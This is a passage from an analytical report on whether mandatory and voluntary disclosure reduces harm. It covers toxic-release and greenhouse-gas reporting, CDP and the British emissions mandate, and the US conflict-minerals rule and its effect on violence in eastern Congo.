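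National figures are more encouraging. Graham and Miller report that releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16 percent between 1995 and 1999, while releases of all listed chemicals fell by 7 percent. Pressure to cut pounds therefore did not always lead firms to cut mainly the milder chemicals. But the carcinogen total also combines different chemicals by weight. Releases of dichloromethane fell by 40 percent, while those of styrene and formaldehyde, two of the three largest, rose by more than a fifth. In Canada, Harrison and Antweiler found signs of a shift from less toxic chemicals to more toxic ones.

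Rates can also overstate improvement in climate reporting. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies covered by the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than other companies did, but not their absolute emissions. Warming depends on total emissions, which can rise even when a company's carbon intensity falls.

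### What a metric needs

A fall in a published figure can be treated as a fall in harm only if the figure has complete coverage, is linked to the harm, is checked by outsiders and is measured the same way over time. The same conditions apply to an AI developer's test results.

Complete coverage includes every site and substance through which the harm can occur. Yang and colleagues favour reporting without thresholds, and Muller recommends as broad a scope as possible. Thresholds spare small businesses paperwork, and there are less burdensome ways to reduce the gaps they leave than removing them. A company could publish one total for all its sites, which would have exposed the increase in the invented example. A regulator can also make it harder to leave the register. Under the greenhouse-gas rules, a plant could stop reporting only after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes or three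 below 15,000, so one slightly better year was not enough. Lists of substances need the same attention, since a factory can replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one that is just as harmful.

A regulator can link the figure to harm by weighting each chemical by its toxicity and by how many people it reaches, but the weights are often uncertain. Currie and Schmieder cite a 1998 EPA review that found complete toxicity screening data for only 7 percent of 3,000 chemicals released in large quantities. It therefore makes sense to publish the pounds alongside the weighted score, so that readers can see how much of a change depends on the weights.

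Outside checks need evidence that the company does not control. EPA contacts factories that report the largest releases or the largest changes, which should catch a sudden implausible drop more easily than a small error repeated every year. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management* notes that researchers still lack standard tools for checking old data, and tests a method that divides each coal-fired power station's reported mercury by the station's activity to make unusual reports stand out. Checks can also clear a company, as when the news organisation ProPublica investigated alarming emissions in the inventory and found that they had never happened.

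Government measurements need scrutiny too. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a way to detect whether local governments switch off air monitors when they expect bad air.

Stability over time means keeping the definitions and the group that reports fixed, or at least making the effect of any change visible. This can conflict with the other requirements, because adding chemicals or improving the measurements means later figures are no longer comparable with earlier ones. EPA's *Releases of Chemicals* (2019) bases its trends only on chemicals that were reportable throughout. This removes the effect of new chemicals, but not of plants that drop below a threshold or change how they estimate. When a factory changes its method, it could calculate one year's releases both ways and publish both results. If the old method gave 1,000 pounds and the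 new one 800, readers would know that 200 pounds of the apparent fall came from the change of method.

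## Investor-requested climate reporting and company emissions

American law forced factories to publish their toxic releases, but company-wide climate reporting began as a request from shareholders that any company could refuse. According to *Carbon Disclosure and Global Decarbonization* (Janzwood 2017), the founders of CDP, the non-profit that collects the figures, first wanted investors to press companies to cut their greenhouse-gas emissions, a plan that had "nothing to do with disclosure". They soon decided that this was politically unrealistic and asked for information instead. CDP has now run for more than twenty years, long enough to assess the results of that choice.

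### How CDP works

In 2002, 35 institutional investors (organisations such as pension funds and insurers that invest other people's money) signed a request that CDP sent to 500 of the world's largest companies. Fewer than half completed the questionnaire. By 2012, about 80 percent of the largest 500 were answering. By 2017, CDP was asking more than 100 questions on behalf of 803 investors.

Companies report their emissions, the risks and opportunities they see in climate change, who manages these, and any targets they have set. CDP divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own chimneys and vehicles, and Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product. For example, the emissions from a driver burning petrol fall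 under the oil company's Scope 3.

Investors who sign the request get private access to the answers. Many companies also post theirs online, and the financial-data company Bloomberg passes CDP data on to its subscribers, according to Grewal's *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*. Since 2007 CDP has also sent requests to suppliers on behalf of large corporate buyers. These suppliers fill in an extra section that only the customers who asked for it can read, according to Deng's *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures Along Supply Chains*. CDP does not verify the suppliers' answers, though it asks whether anyone else has.

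Since 2016 CDP has given companies a letter grade based on four levels, which it calls disclosure, awareness, management and leadership. Filling in the form is not enough for an A, but the grade also rewards good reporting and management, so it can't be used in place of the emissions figures. For 2025, 877 of the more than 22,000 companies that reported made the A List, according to CDP Turkey's *CDP 2025 Scoring Results and A List Announced*.

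In 2011 CDP returned to its founders' original aim with an initiative called Carbon Action. The initiative asked companies in heavily polluting industries to set and publish targets for cutting emissions, and to invest in cuts that would pay for themselves. Companies could still refuse, and CDP had no power to enforce the targets they set.

### Who volunteers

Suppose a retailer that has already ordered solar panels answers CDP's questionnaire, while a rival with no such plans ignores it. A year later, the retailer's emissions have fallen by 10 percent and the rival's have not changed. Someone who simply compared the two would attribute the whole 10 percent to CDP, although the retailer would have installed the panels anyway. Difference-in-differences does not solve this problem, because the two companies' emissions would have diverged even without the questionnaire. Researchers can match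 companies by size, industry and past emissions, but not by plans that only the managers know about.

*Institutional Investors, Climate Disclosure, and Carbon Emissions*, by Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal, is the broadest study of CDP, covering more than 7,000 listed companies in 51 countries from 2003 to 2020. Companies were more likely to answer CDP when its signatories owned more of their shares. This held when the researchers looked only at changes in ownership that probably had nothing to do with the company's climate policy, so it is fairly good evidence that investors' requests produce disclosure.

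Cohen and colleagues also found that emissions fell after companies disclosed, including when they compared new disclosers with similar companies. This evidence is weaker because a company chooses when to start disclosing and may do so because it expects good news. They did find signs of the reactions that an action cycle needs. Once the biggest emitters had disclosed, investors were more likely to raise climate issues with them and held fewer of their shares. But selling shares puts pressure on a company only if it raises the company's cost of capital or worries its managers, and the buyer may care less about emissions than the seller did.

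Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Firm Commitments*, show strong selection in which companies set emissions targets. Of the 17,385 listed companies in their 2011–2019 sample, 1,957 had reported a target to CDP. Within an industry, companies were more likely to set one if their emissions were lower or had fallen. Tobacco companies had targets in 41 percent of the yearly records, compared with around 10 percent for oil and gas companies.

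### What the targets changed

Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies that set targets cut their direct emissions more than companies of similar size in the same industry, but only in the short run. After three years, the difference had mostly disappeared. Targets for carbon intensity instead of total emissions had no significant effect, even on intensity.

The way companies design their targets may be part of the explanation. Bolton and Kacperczyk compared each target's base year, the year from which a company measures its progress, with the two years on either side. Companies, especially heavy emitters, tended to pick a year of unusually high emissions. If a company emitted 120,000 tonnes in its worst recent year and emits 100,000 now, a promise to cut 20 percent from the worst year means reaching 96,000 tonnes, only 4 percent below its current emissions. The average promised cut rose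 from 18.5 percent in 2011 to 30.5 percent in 2019, but companies gave themselves so much longer to meet their targets that the promised cut per year shrank.

Total emissions matter more for the climate than the emissions of the companies that volunteered, and Bolton and Kacperczyk report that the total for listed companies barely changed. This is unsurprising, because if companies responsible for a fifth of emissions cut theirs by an extra 5 percent, the total falls by only 1 percent. However, their test of the total used seven yearly observations, too few to detect a modest effect. The journal version of *Firm Commitments* still concludes that the movement attracted willing companies and met more resistance from those that most needed to change.

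One would expect better results from investors who act together and choose the heavy emitters themselves. Climate Action 100+, launched in December 2017, is the largest such effort. At its peak in 2023, it had more than 700 investor members, who together managed $68 trillion. Teams of investors meet with about 170 of the world's biggest corporate polluters, ask them to act on climate change, and can back up the request with their votes at shareholder meetings. Its supporters cite successes such as the targets Shell announced jointly with investors in 2018.

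Hastreiter (2024), in *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?*, compared these companies with similar ones that the coalition had not approached. Between 2014 and 2022, the coalition had no detectable effect on their carbon emissions per unit of output. It did lead them to set more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but not short-term ones. The effect on targets came entirely from a second group of companies, which investors may have picked because they already knew them to be receptive. Targets did not change significantly in the first group, which investors were less likely to have picked for that reason. Hastreiter works at a research centre that supplies data to the coalition, which if anything makes the unfavourable result more believable.

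Long-term targets have since become common. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, count 70 companies with a net-zero target in 2019 and 1,236 in 2024, out of 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries. A net-zero target is a promise, usually for 2050, to emit no more greenhouse gas than the company removes or offsets. They compared companies before and after adopting a target with similar companies that had not adopted one. Adopters' emissions mostly fell slightly more, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Adopters did improve some of the more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before they announced their targets, which suggests the announcement was part of a change already under way. It is too early to say what most of these targets will achieve.

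### Missing a target

A target might still constrain a company if missing it had consequences. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023) examined this using the 1,041 companies in CDP's data that had targets for 2020. Of these, 633 reported success, 88 reported failure, and 320 never reported an outcome. The companies that reported no outcome had tended to be behind schedule, and most had stopped mentioning the target before 2020, so the pandemic cannot explain their silence.

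The failures drew little attention. The news media covered three of the 88, and only 16 of the companies said outright in their sustainability reports that they had missed the target. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices when CDP released the results to investors, or afterwards in the companies' environmental ratings, their press coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. By contrast, companies' environmental scores from two rating agencies rose by about 2 and 4 percent after the companies reported setting a target.

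The study covered only 88 failures, so it could have overlooked a small penalty, and a company may have good reasons to miss a target. But the few failures that made headlines did draw a response. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by 5.8 and 4.2 percent more than expected around the time of news stories about their missed targets, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. This is weak evidence, since there are only two companies and other news may have moved their shares, but it fits the idea that the action cycle failed because readers never received the information in a form they could use.

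Customers seem to use climate disclosure more effectively than investors do. Deng studied suppliers whose customers joined CDP's supply-chain programme between 2007 and 2019, and found that the suppliers' direct emissions fell by 6.9 to 8 percent relative to those of similar suppliers. Selection bias is a smaller problem here because suppliers don't decide when their customers join, but some may remain because buyers may join just when their whole industry is under pressure. The paper is also preliminary and relies partly on estimated emissions.

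The effect was stronger where the supplier had less bargaining power, which makes sense because a buyer can take its next order elsewhere. Most shareholders, by contrast, own a small share of a company and gain little from pressing it. Because the suppliers' detailed answers stay private, publicity may have had little to do with the cuts. The cuts seem to have happened because buyers with power over the suppliers read the figures.

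### When reporting became compulsory

In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies incorporated there to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. Because these companies could no longer choose whether to disclose, researchers could compare them with similar European companies that did not have to.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) uses unusually good emissions data. The data come from the European Union's emissions trading scheme, which has capped total emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. The owner of each site must hold an allowance for every tonne it emits, and outside verifiers check the figures. Downar and colleagues traced the sites to their owners and added up each company's emissions from 2009 to 2018. The method of measurement stayed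 the same when the British law took effect, so a switch from rough estimates to better ones cannot explain the result, as it might for the toxic-release figures.

British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to listed companies elsewhere in the EU, with no significant change in their gross margins. The size of the cut is surprising, because each site's emissions were already in the trading scheme's public register and more than two-thirds of the British companies were taking part in CDP. The law added almost no public information about these sites. It required each company to report its total emissions in a document that directors must approve.

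The 8 percent may overstate the fall in total emissions, because the trading scheme fixes the number of allowances. When a British company needs fewer, another company can buy them and emit more, now or later. Downar and colleagues also had no data on the companies' sites outside Europe. They cite a study that found no sign of the kind of leakage that Yang and colleagues found among American power plants, but they could not rule it out.

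Grewal compared British companies that had been publishing their emissions voluntarily with companies in other countries that had done the same. Both groups had chosen to disclose, which removes much of the selection problem. After the law took effect, the British companies' emissions fell by 11.8 percent relative to the others. Britain had other carbon policies at the time, including a minimum carbon price, so Grewal left out companies they might have affected. A comparison with private British companies, which the law did not cover, gave similar results.

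Grewal argues that mandatory reporting changes companies that already reported voluntarily because it lets them learn about their competitors. For example, if only five of ten brewers report voluntarily, one brewer might rank first for low emissions. If a law then makes the other five report and three turn out to be cleaner, that brewer drops from first of five to fourth of ten, even though its own emissions haven't changed. Companies whose ranking worsened this way later made larger cuts, especially if they saw their emissions as a risk to their reputation. A voluntary scheme cannot easily produce this effect because the rankings are incomplete when some companies don't report.

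Grewal also found larger cuts in industries with high emissions, especially among companies that worried about regulation. Companies seem to have read the reporting law as a sign that carbon taxes or limits might follow, and acted early. If so, part of the benefit of disclosure depends on companies expecting stronger regulation, and may fade if they stop expecting it.

### What the British evidence leaves open

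Witney (2026), in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, reviews the British studies and concludes that the law probably reduced emissions. Jouvenot and Krueger estimate a fall of 16 percent, while Downar and colleagues estimate 8 percent. The two studies used different companies and different data, so averaging their estimates would make little sense. The 8 percent estimate uses the best measurements, but it covers only direct emissions from sites in the trading scheme. Tang and Demeritt, who had no foreign comparison group, found few large cuts among 139 companies and thought that outside factors explained some of them.

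Nobody has established why companies responded. The usual explanation is pressure from investors, and Jouvenot and Krueger found that institutions sold shares in high emitters after the law. But Witney knows of no evidence that these sales, or meetings with investors, caused the British cuts, and companies do not seem to react to small changes in their cost of capital. Tang and Demeritt's interviews suggest that motives varied by industry. Energy-intensive companies saw a chance to save money, utilities responded to their regulators, and some other companies worried about their reputation. Many in this last group had never measured their emissions before the law required it.

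If companies cut emissions by removing waste they had overlooked, they can do so only once, and longer reports will not produce the same cuts again. Witney suspects that the cuts were of this easy kind and does not expect them to recur every year. The British studies also do not cover Scope 3 emissions, which make up most of the footprint of most companies, because the 2013 law did not require companies to report them. The studies also do not show how a private company with a few owners would respond.

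### What law followed

Voluntary reporting helped bring about compulsory reporting in Britain. The Climate Change Act of 2008 required ministers to make companies report their emissions by April 2012 or explain to Parliament why they had not. According to Grewal, a government-commissioned report then described how companies that reported voluntarily had saved money and improved their relations with investors. In March 2012 ministers told Parliament they had not introduced a requirement because it might burden business unnecessarily, but they announced one three months later.

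Each later step in Britain has added more reporting. Some large private companies have had specific reporting duties since 2019. Many companies must now describe their climate risks and strategy, following the framework of the international Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. In 2025 the government consulted on new reporting standards and on making certain companies adopt and carry out climate transition plans. That would be a planning duty, a legal requirement to write a plan for managing a risk, with the contents left to the company. How much it limited emissions would depend on whether a regulator could reject a weak plan.

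The European Union went further but later weakened its rules. A 2014 directive required large listed companies to publish environmental information, and in 2022 the EU adopted a much more detailed reporting law meant to cover tens of thousands of companies. A separate 2024 law on companies' responsibility for harm in their supply chains required the largest companies to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan. In December 2025, after complaints about cost and competitiveness, EU negotiators agreed to drop this requirement. They also limited the reporting law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which exempted most of the companies it was meant to cover. The changes became law in early 2026.

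In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, adopted a climate-reporting rule in March 2024 after dropping the Scope 3 requirement from its draft. States and business groups sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule in court. In September 2025, the EPA proposed to end most of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, whose effect on power plants Yang and colleagues had studied.

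California passed two climate disclosure laws of its own in 2023, neither of which limits emissions. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027. The other requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate-related financial risk. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked the second law while it considered a challenge, but let the first go ahead. Because so many large companies do business in California, the first could replace much of what the SEC abandoned.

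The voluntary system has held up better than some of the laws. CDP reports that 640 investors with $127 trillion in assets backed its request in 2025, which is fewer investors than in 2017 but more money. The number of companies that responded was close to the 2024 record of 22,777 reported in BusinessGreen's *CDP*.

Company climate reporting has mostly led to more reporting, and since 2025 to less in some places. Binding limits came about separately. The EU's cap took effect eight years before Britain's reporting duty, and California capped emissions from industry and power stations a decade before it passed its company reporting laws. The EU's cap also produced the best disclosure data, because regulators must count tonnes of emissions to enforce a limit on them. In the staged programmes for ships and large buildings, however, reporting came before limits.

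CDP and the laws that followed it can't be said to have prevented limits on companies, because the opponents who defeated the SEC's reporting rule would presumably have fought a cap even harder. The EU's requirement that companies carry out a transition plan was the closest that company reporting came to a substantive constraint, but lawmakers repealed it before any company had to comply.

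## Conflict minerals and reporting on harm in a distant supply chain

American companies that report on conflict minerals have to account for harm done at mines they have never visited, by armed men who are unlikely to read the reports. The owner of a refinery or power station, by contrast, controls the emissions it reports.

The mines are in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. At least 3 million people died in the country during the Second Congo War of 1998 to 2003, and fighting in the east has continued since. An estimated 120 armed groups were active there in 2020. Some make money from mining, for example by charging diggers a daily fee to enter a mine. In July 2010, the US Congress tried to cut off this income with Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks.

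### What companies must do

Section 1502 required the SEC to write a reporting rule, which it adopted in August 2012. Companies filed their first reports in 2014. The rule covers four minerals: tantalum, used in phone capacitors; tin, used in solder; tungsten, used in drill bits and cutting tools; and gold, used in jewellery and electronics. It applies to companies listed in the United States that make products needing one of these minerals, or hire others to make them. According to the SEC's *Conflict Minerals* (2012), these companies must disclose every year whether any of the minerals came from Congo or one of the nine adjoining countries.

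A company first makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a standard questionnaire. If it concludes that its minerals came from outside the region or from scrap, it files a short form that states this conclusion and describes the inquiry. If it has reason to think they may have come from the region, it must carry out due diligence, following recognised guidelines to investigate where the minerals came from, who handled them and whether they benefited armed groups. According to *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the only suitable guidelines are those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The company then files a longer Conflict Minerals Report. The forms are due each year on 31 May and cover the previous calendar year.

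The rule does not prohibit any purchases. A company could report that its tin had helped to fund a militia and still comply. The rule also requires less work from a company that stops buying from the region altogether, since it can then skip the due diligence and the longer report, even if the mine it used to buy from had no militia nearby.

### From a phone maker to a militia

Park (2014), in *Targeted Social Transparency as Global Corporate Strategy*, treats Section 1502 as a special kind of targeted transparency, aimed at social harm in a particular part of the world. For it to work, the action cycle has to reach much further than from a diner to a restaurant kitchen. Take a phone company whose capacitors contain tantalum:

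| What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The phone company traces its tantalum to a smelter | Suppliers do not answer, or answer wrongly |
| The smelter traces its ore to a mine | Smuggled ore carries false papers |
| Investors or customers favour companies with clean supply chains | They cannot tell from the reports which companies those are |
| The company gets the smelter to drop mines that pay militias | The smelter has other customers |
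| The militia cannot sell its ore elsewhere | Many buyers do not have to report |
| The militia cannot replace the income | It taxes roads and farms, or loots villages |
| With less money, the militia fights less | It has other reasons to fight, or a foreign backer |

If each of these seven steps worked four times out of five, independently of the others, all seven would work only about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Companies can skip some steps by changing suppliers before any reader complains. But the last three steps depend on people in central Africa and on buyers in other countries, over whom neither the company nor the SEC has much control.

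Those steps look especially weak. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), an evaluation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how armed groups raise money from timber, crops, kidnapping and roadblocks. M23, a rebel movement backed by Rwanda, earned an average of $27,000 a month at a single crossing into Uganda by taxing people who carried goods across on foot. Experts told GAO that minerals help sustain the conflict but are not its main cause. They also pointed to ethnic tensions, a weak and corrupt state, poverty, and interference by neighbouring countries.

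### What the companies found out

In 2023, 1,017 companies filed reports, and GAO examined a random sample of 100. After their initial inquiries, an estimated 47 percent of companies thought some of their minerals might have come from Congo or its neighbours, 33 percent could not tell, and 15 percent said none had. Most then conducted due diligence, but an estimated 62 percent of those companies still could not determine whether their minerals came from the region.

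A company may fail to trace its minerals even if it tries. It may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers, and some electronic parts pass back and forth between the same factories several times before they move on. An estimated 43 percent of companies said that suppliers had sent incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers describe everything they sell instead of the parts a particular customer buys, so a phone maker may receive a list of smelters that never handled its tantalum. Smelters regard the origin of their ore as a trade secret, and some programmes that audit them publish only a combined list of source countries for all the smelters they cover.

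After ten years of reporting, companies had shown no sign of solving the problem of tracing their minerals. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2022) reports that, in the 2021 filings, 47 percent of the companies that did due diligence could not determine the origin of their minerals. That is 15 percentage points higher than the earlier estimate, but each estimate has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The difference has a margin of about 14 points (√(10² + 10²)), so the increase is only just distinguishable from chance.

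Readers most need to know whether a company's minerals financed an armed group. Only 15 percent of the companies that did due diligence in 2023 said they had been able to find out, and all of those said that their minerals had not. Yet a survey published the same year by the International Peace Information Service, a research group, found armed groups at 29 percent of the mines it covered. Investors could not have used these reports to identify the worst companies and sell their shares. The law professor Jeff Schwartz argued in 2016 that the early filings held too little information for the law to work as intended, in a passage that the House Financial Services Committee (2026) quotes in a letter to President Trump.

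### What happened to the violence

Simply comparing the number of attacks before and after the law would be misleading. Violence in eastern Congo stayed roughly level from 2004 to 2016, then rose until 2021. GAO's experts attributed the rise partly to shifting alliances between militias, the emergence of a new militia called CODECO, and the growing strength of another, the Allied Democratic Forces. M23 took up arms again in November 2021.

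GAO instead used a larger version of difference-in-differences. It compared the parts of eastern Congo that the law was likely to affect most with those it was likely to affect less, before and after July 2010, using monthly data up to December 2022. In simplified form, the model is

violence = territory effect + month effect + *b* × (most affected × after July 2010) + other factors + error

The territory effect accounts for lasting differences between places, such as their geography. The month effect accounts for anything that affected the whole region at once, such as an approaching election. The other factors include mineral prices, rainfall, earlier violence and violence nearby. After these adjustments, *b* is the estimated effect of the law, and it would be negative if the law had reduced violence.

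GAO found no evidence of a reduction in the number of violent events or in the likelihood that any occurred. It found that violence had spread in the territories that were most exposed to the law and had informal gold mines, where people dig by hand or with simple tools, but found no such spread around tantalum, tin and tungsten mines. In a separate analysis, violence in eight of the neighbouring countries changed about as much as in other poor countries that the law did not cover.

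GAO's main conclusion, that the rule "has not reduced violence", is slightly stronger than its analysis supports, because the data might not reveal a small reduction in a war with so many other causes. But the analysis does not support the claim that the law brought peace.

Economists had reported worse results before GAO did. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, used data on the locations of attacks and found that the law had increased the looting of civilians and shifted battles towards gold-mining territories. They attribute the looting to militias replacing lost income. This makes sense because a militia that collects a daily fee at a mine gains if the miners stay and keep working, and once it loses the mine it has less reason to spare nearby villages.

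Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, estimate that in a territory with an average number of gold mines, the law made battles 44 percent more common, looting 51 percent and violence against civilians 28 percent, compared with the average before the law. A 2023 study that GAO summarises found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo up to 2016. It also found signs of heavy job losses at tantalum, tin and tungsten mines. Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog, gives the estimated fall in the number of workers as 42 to 51 percent. The study's author explains the extra violence by saying that miners who lose their pay have more reason to join a militia.

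The shift towards gold is a form of leakage. American companies must report gold, but most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, whose buyers do not file with the SEC. Gold is also much harder to trace than the other three minerals. Miners extract those with surrounding rock that helps to show where they came from, while gold is easy to separate and melt, and valuable amounts are small enough to carry in a bag. A militia that finds it harder to sell tin therefore has good reason to fight over a gold mine.

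### Disclosure or withdrawal

Parker and Vadheim's results cover the years before 2013, and no company filed a report until 2014, so readers acting on published reports cannot have caused the looting they found. Buyers seem to have reacted to the prospect of having to report, many of them by leaving the region. A Rwandan minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" minerals market instead of a conflict-free one. For a manufacturer many steps removed from the mine, avoiding the whole region was much cheaper than working out which mines were clean.

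In September 2010, two months after Dodd-Frank became law, the Congolese president suspended small-scale mining in the eastern provinces for about six months. A study that compares the periods before and after July 2010 may attribute some of the damage from this ban to the American law. People disagree about whether the president would have imposed the ban without American pressure.

The SEC, whose rule GAO was judging, similarly objected that GAO had blamed the rule for the effects of Section 1502 itself. GAO replied that companies and governments had begun to respond as soon as the act passed, so a later starting date would have missed part of the effect. This is a reasonable way to assess what Congress did, but it means that GAO measured a package that included the threat of reporting, the departure of buyers, and the reports themselves, and nobody has isolated the effect of the reports.

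The SEC also called the statistics flawed and said they did not justify conclusions about cause and effect. In response, GAO changed how it defined the most affected territories, published its equations, and checked whether the surge in violence after 2017 explained the results. The findings stayed much the same. A third complaint was that the data on violence miss some attacks because they come from news reports, social media and local organisations. This could bias the results if reporting improved faster near gold mines than elsewhere. GAO tested whether the main local organisation's contributions affected its conclusions and found that they did not.

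The SEC also accused GAO of choosing studies that agreed with it and omitting or misdescribing others. GAO replied that the studies it omitted were irrelevant or fell below its standards of evidence. GAO modelled its analysis on the economists' work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be. If they all share a mistake, such as blaming Dodd-Frank for the Congolese mining ban, repeating the analysis will not reveal it. The evidence that the law did harm in its first years is fairly consistent, but the exact size of that harm is much less certain, and the cause of the later violence is even less certain.

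### Tracing and audits

The most favourable findings are about how companies buy. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) found from the companies' filings that responsible sourcing had increased over time. People in the industry told GAO much the same. The rule gave companies a reason to question their suppliers and sometimes drop them, and the largest companies had enough buying power to insist on answers.

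Much of this work happens at the smelters. Relatively few smelters process these minerals worldwide, so auditors can check them far more easily than thousands of mines and factories. The audit programmes publish lists of smelters that meet their standards for responsible sourcing. An estimated 79 percent of the companies that filed in 2023 used data from such a programme, and one company told GAO that it had removed every smelter that did not conform from its supply chain.

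Tracing schemes operate closer to the mines. Ore from an approved mine goes into a bag with a numbered tag, which is meant to stay with it until export. The schemes also record incidents along the way. One organisation logged 1,613 alleged incidents in one year and classed 159 as highly serious. In one case, a militia fired shots around a mine, burned down a mining police officer's house and kidnapped his wife and children. Before the schemes existed, downstream companies would have had little chance of hearing about such incidents.

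The schemes appear to have done some good. According to a 2020 report that GAO cites, households in areas with them reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers. In 2017 the US State Department credited tracing with reducing the presence of armed groups around tantalum, tin and tungsten mines, though not around gold mines. The International Peace Information Service found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35 percent of the small tantalum, tin and tungsten mines and at 55 percent of the small gold mines. The difference is consistent with tracing having worked where it was practical, but part of it may also be due to militias moving to gold and industrial companies taking over and guarding some mines.

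These gains have proved fragile. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had let ore from unapproved mines, including some occupied by armed groups, pass as ore from approved ones. By late 2023, United Nations investigators had found that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province and that armed groups were widely interfering in mines there. Some smelters have left the audit programmes, arguing that many of their direct customers do not have to report to the SEC.

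### What law followed

The United States has not used this law to restrict the trade in conflict minerals, and its reporting rule has become weaker. The rule originally required some companies to describe products as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" (DRC stands for the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Business groups sued. In April 2014, a federal appeals court rejected most of their arguments but held that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment right to free speech, according to a statement by SEC (2014) staff. The court viewed the phrase as more than a neutral fact because it made a company tell customers that its products were morally tainted.

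The court confirmed its decision in August 2015, according to Hunton's *2016 Conflict Minerals Form Due* (2016), and the government decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. The ruling left the other reporting requirements in place but removed the one piece of information that a shopper could have understood at a glance. Someone comparing two phones would have to find the makers' filings on their websites and read about supplier surveys and smelter lists.

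Few companies had their filings independently audited. The SEC's staff required an audit only if a company chose to call a product conflict-free, which gave companies a good reason to avoid the label. None of the 100 companies in GAO's sample had used it, and only seven of all 1,017 companies that filed included an audit. After the final judgment in April 2017, the staff also said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that stopped after the country-of-origin inquiry (Gibson Dunn 2017). The SEC's commissioners could still enforce the full rule, and most companies have continued to file the longer report. But the number of filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, before rising slightly in 2023. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market explain part of the decline. People in the industry told GAO that some companies may also have stopped filing because they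 did not expect the SEC to punish them.

The European Union went further than the United States. The European Parliament had been calling since 2010 for a law like Section 1502, and in 2017 the EU adopted a regulation on the same four minerals, which has applied since January 2021. It covers businesses that import the ores and metals above set quantities. These importers are far closer to the smelter than a phone maker is, so they have less of the supply chain to trace. They must identify the risk that their purchases finance armed groups, manage it, arrange independent audits and report publicly every year. National authorities check that they comply. The regulation applies to conflict-affected and high-risk areas worldwide, so an importer cannot escape it by switching from Congo to another war zone.

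This is more than a reporting duty, since an importer that honestly reported doing nothing would be breaking the law. It is closest to a planning duty, because the importer decides how to respond to most of the risks it finds. Section 1502 clearly served as a model, but the companies' reports cannot have started the process, because the European Parliament first asked for a law more than three years before any company filed a report.

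The firmest limit is a certification system run by the countries of Africa's Great Lakes region, which allows minerals to be legally exported only if they come from mines that have passed an inspection. Heads of state endorsed the system in December 2010, again long before the first American reports, and it applies where the harm occurs. But the system is hard to enforce. From 2017 to 2021, Congo's inspectors reached only about two-thirds of the country's small mines. Exporting gold legally costs 12 or 19 percent of its value, depending on the province, which makes smuggling attractive.

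The American rule has so far survived several attempts to end it. In 2017 The Intercept published *Draft Presidential Memorandum Suspending Conflict Minerals Rule*, a plan to suspend the rule for two years that never took effect. Bill Huizenga, vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, introduced a repeal bill in January 2026. The committee approved it 30 to 24, according to the legislation tracker wtfvote.us, and by June it was waiting for a vote in the full House. The rule still applied unchanged to the reports due that month.

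Also in June, Huizenga and French Hill, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, asked President Trump to end the rule himself, or at least to revise or waive it. They argue that the rule drives American companies out of central Africa and leaves its minerals to China. Their letter cites GAO's finding on violence and a 2015 figure for compliance of $709 million and six million hours of staff time. It does not mention that GAO also credited the rule with better tracing.

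The president can end the reporting duty only after certifying that armed groups no longer take part in the mineral trade and profit from it, and GAO's evidence shows that they still do. The president can more easily justify a waiver, which requires only finding that it serves national security, but a waiver can last at most two years. GAO's 2024 evaluation was the last that Dodd-Frank required, so no agency now has to check how the rule affects violence in Congo.

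## How reporting has led to binding rules

Congress ordered binding standards for toxic air pollution in November 1990, seventeen months after the first Toxics Release Inventory figures came out. The European Union made ships monitor their carbon dioxide emissions from 2018 and began charging for those emissions in 2024. New York City made owners of large private buildings report their energy use from 2011 and capped the buildings' emissions from 2024. In each case, there were also other pressures for limits.

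### What a report can contribute to a law

A report can change legislators' minds about how big a problem is. It can also supply a baseline, which a law needs if it requires companies to cut emissions by a fifth. If nobody has already measured the emissions, each company can argue for a baseline that makes its cuts look larger, as companies did when they measured their voluntary climate targets against years of unusually high emissions.

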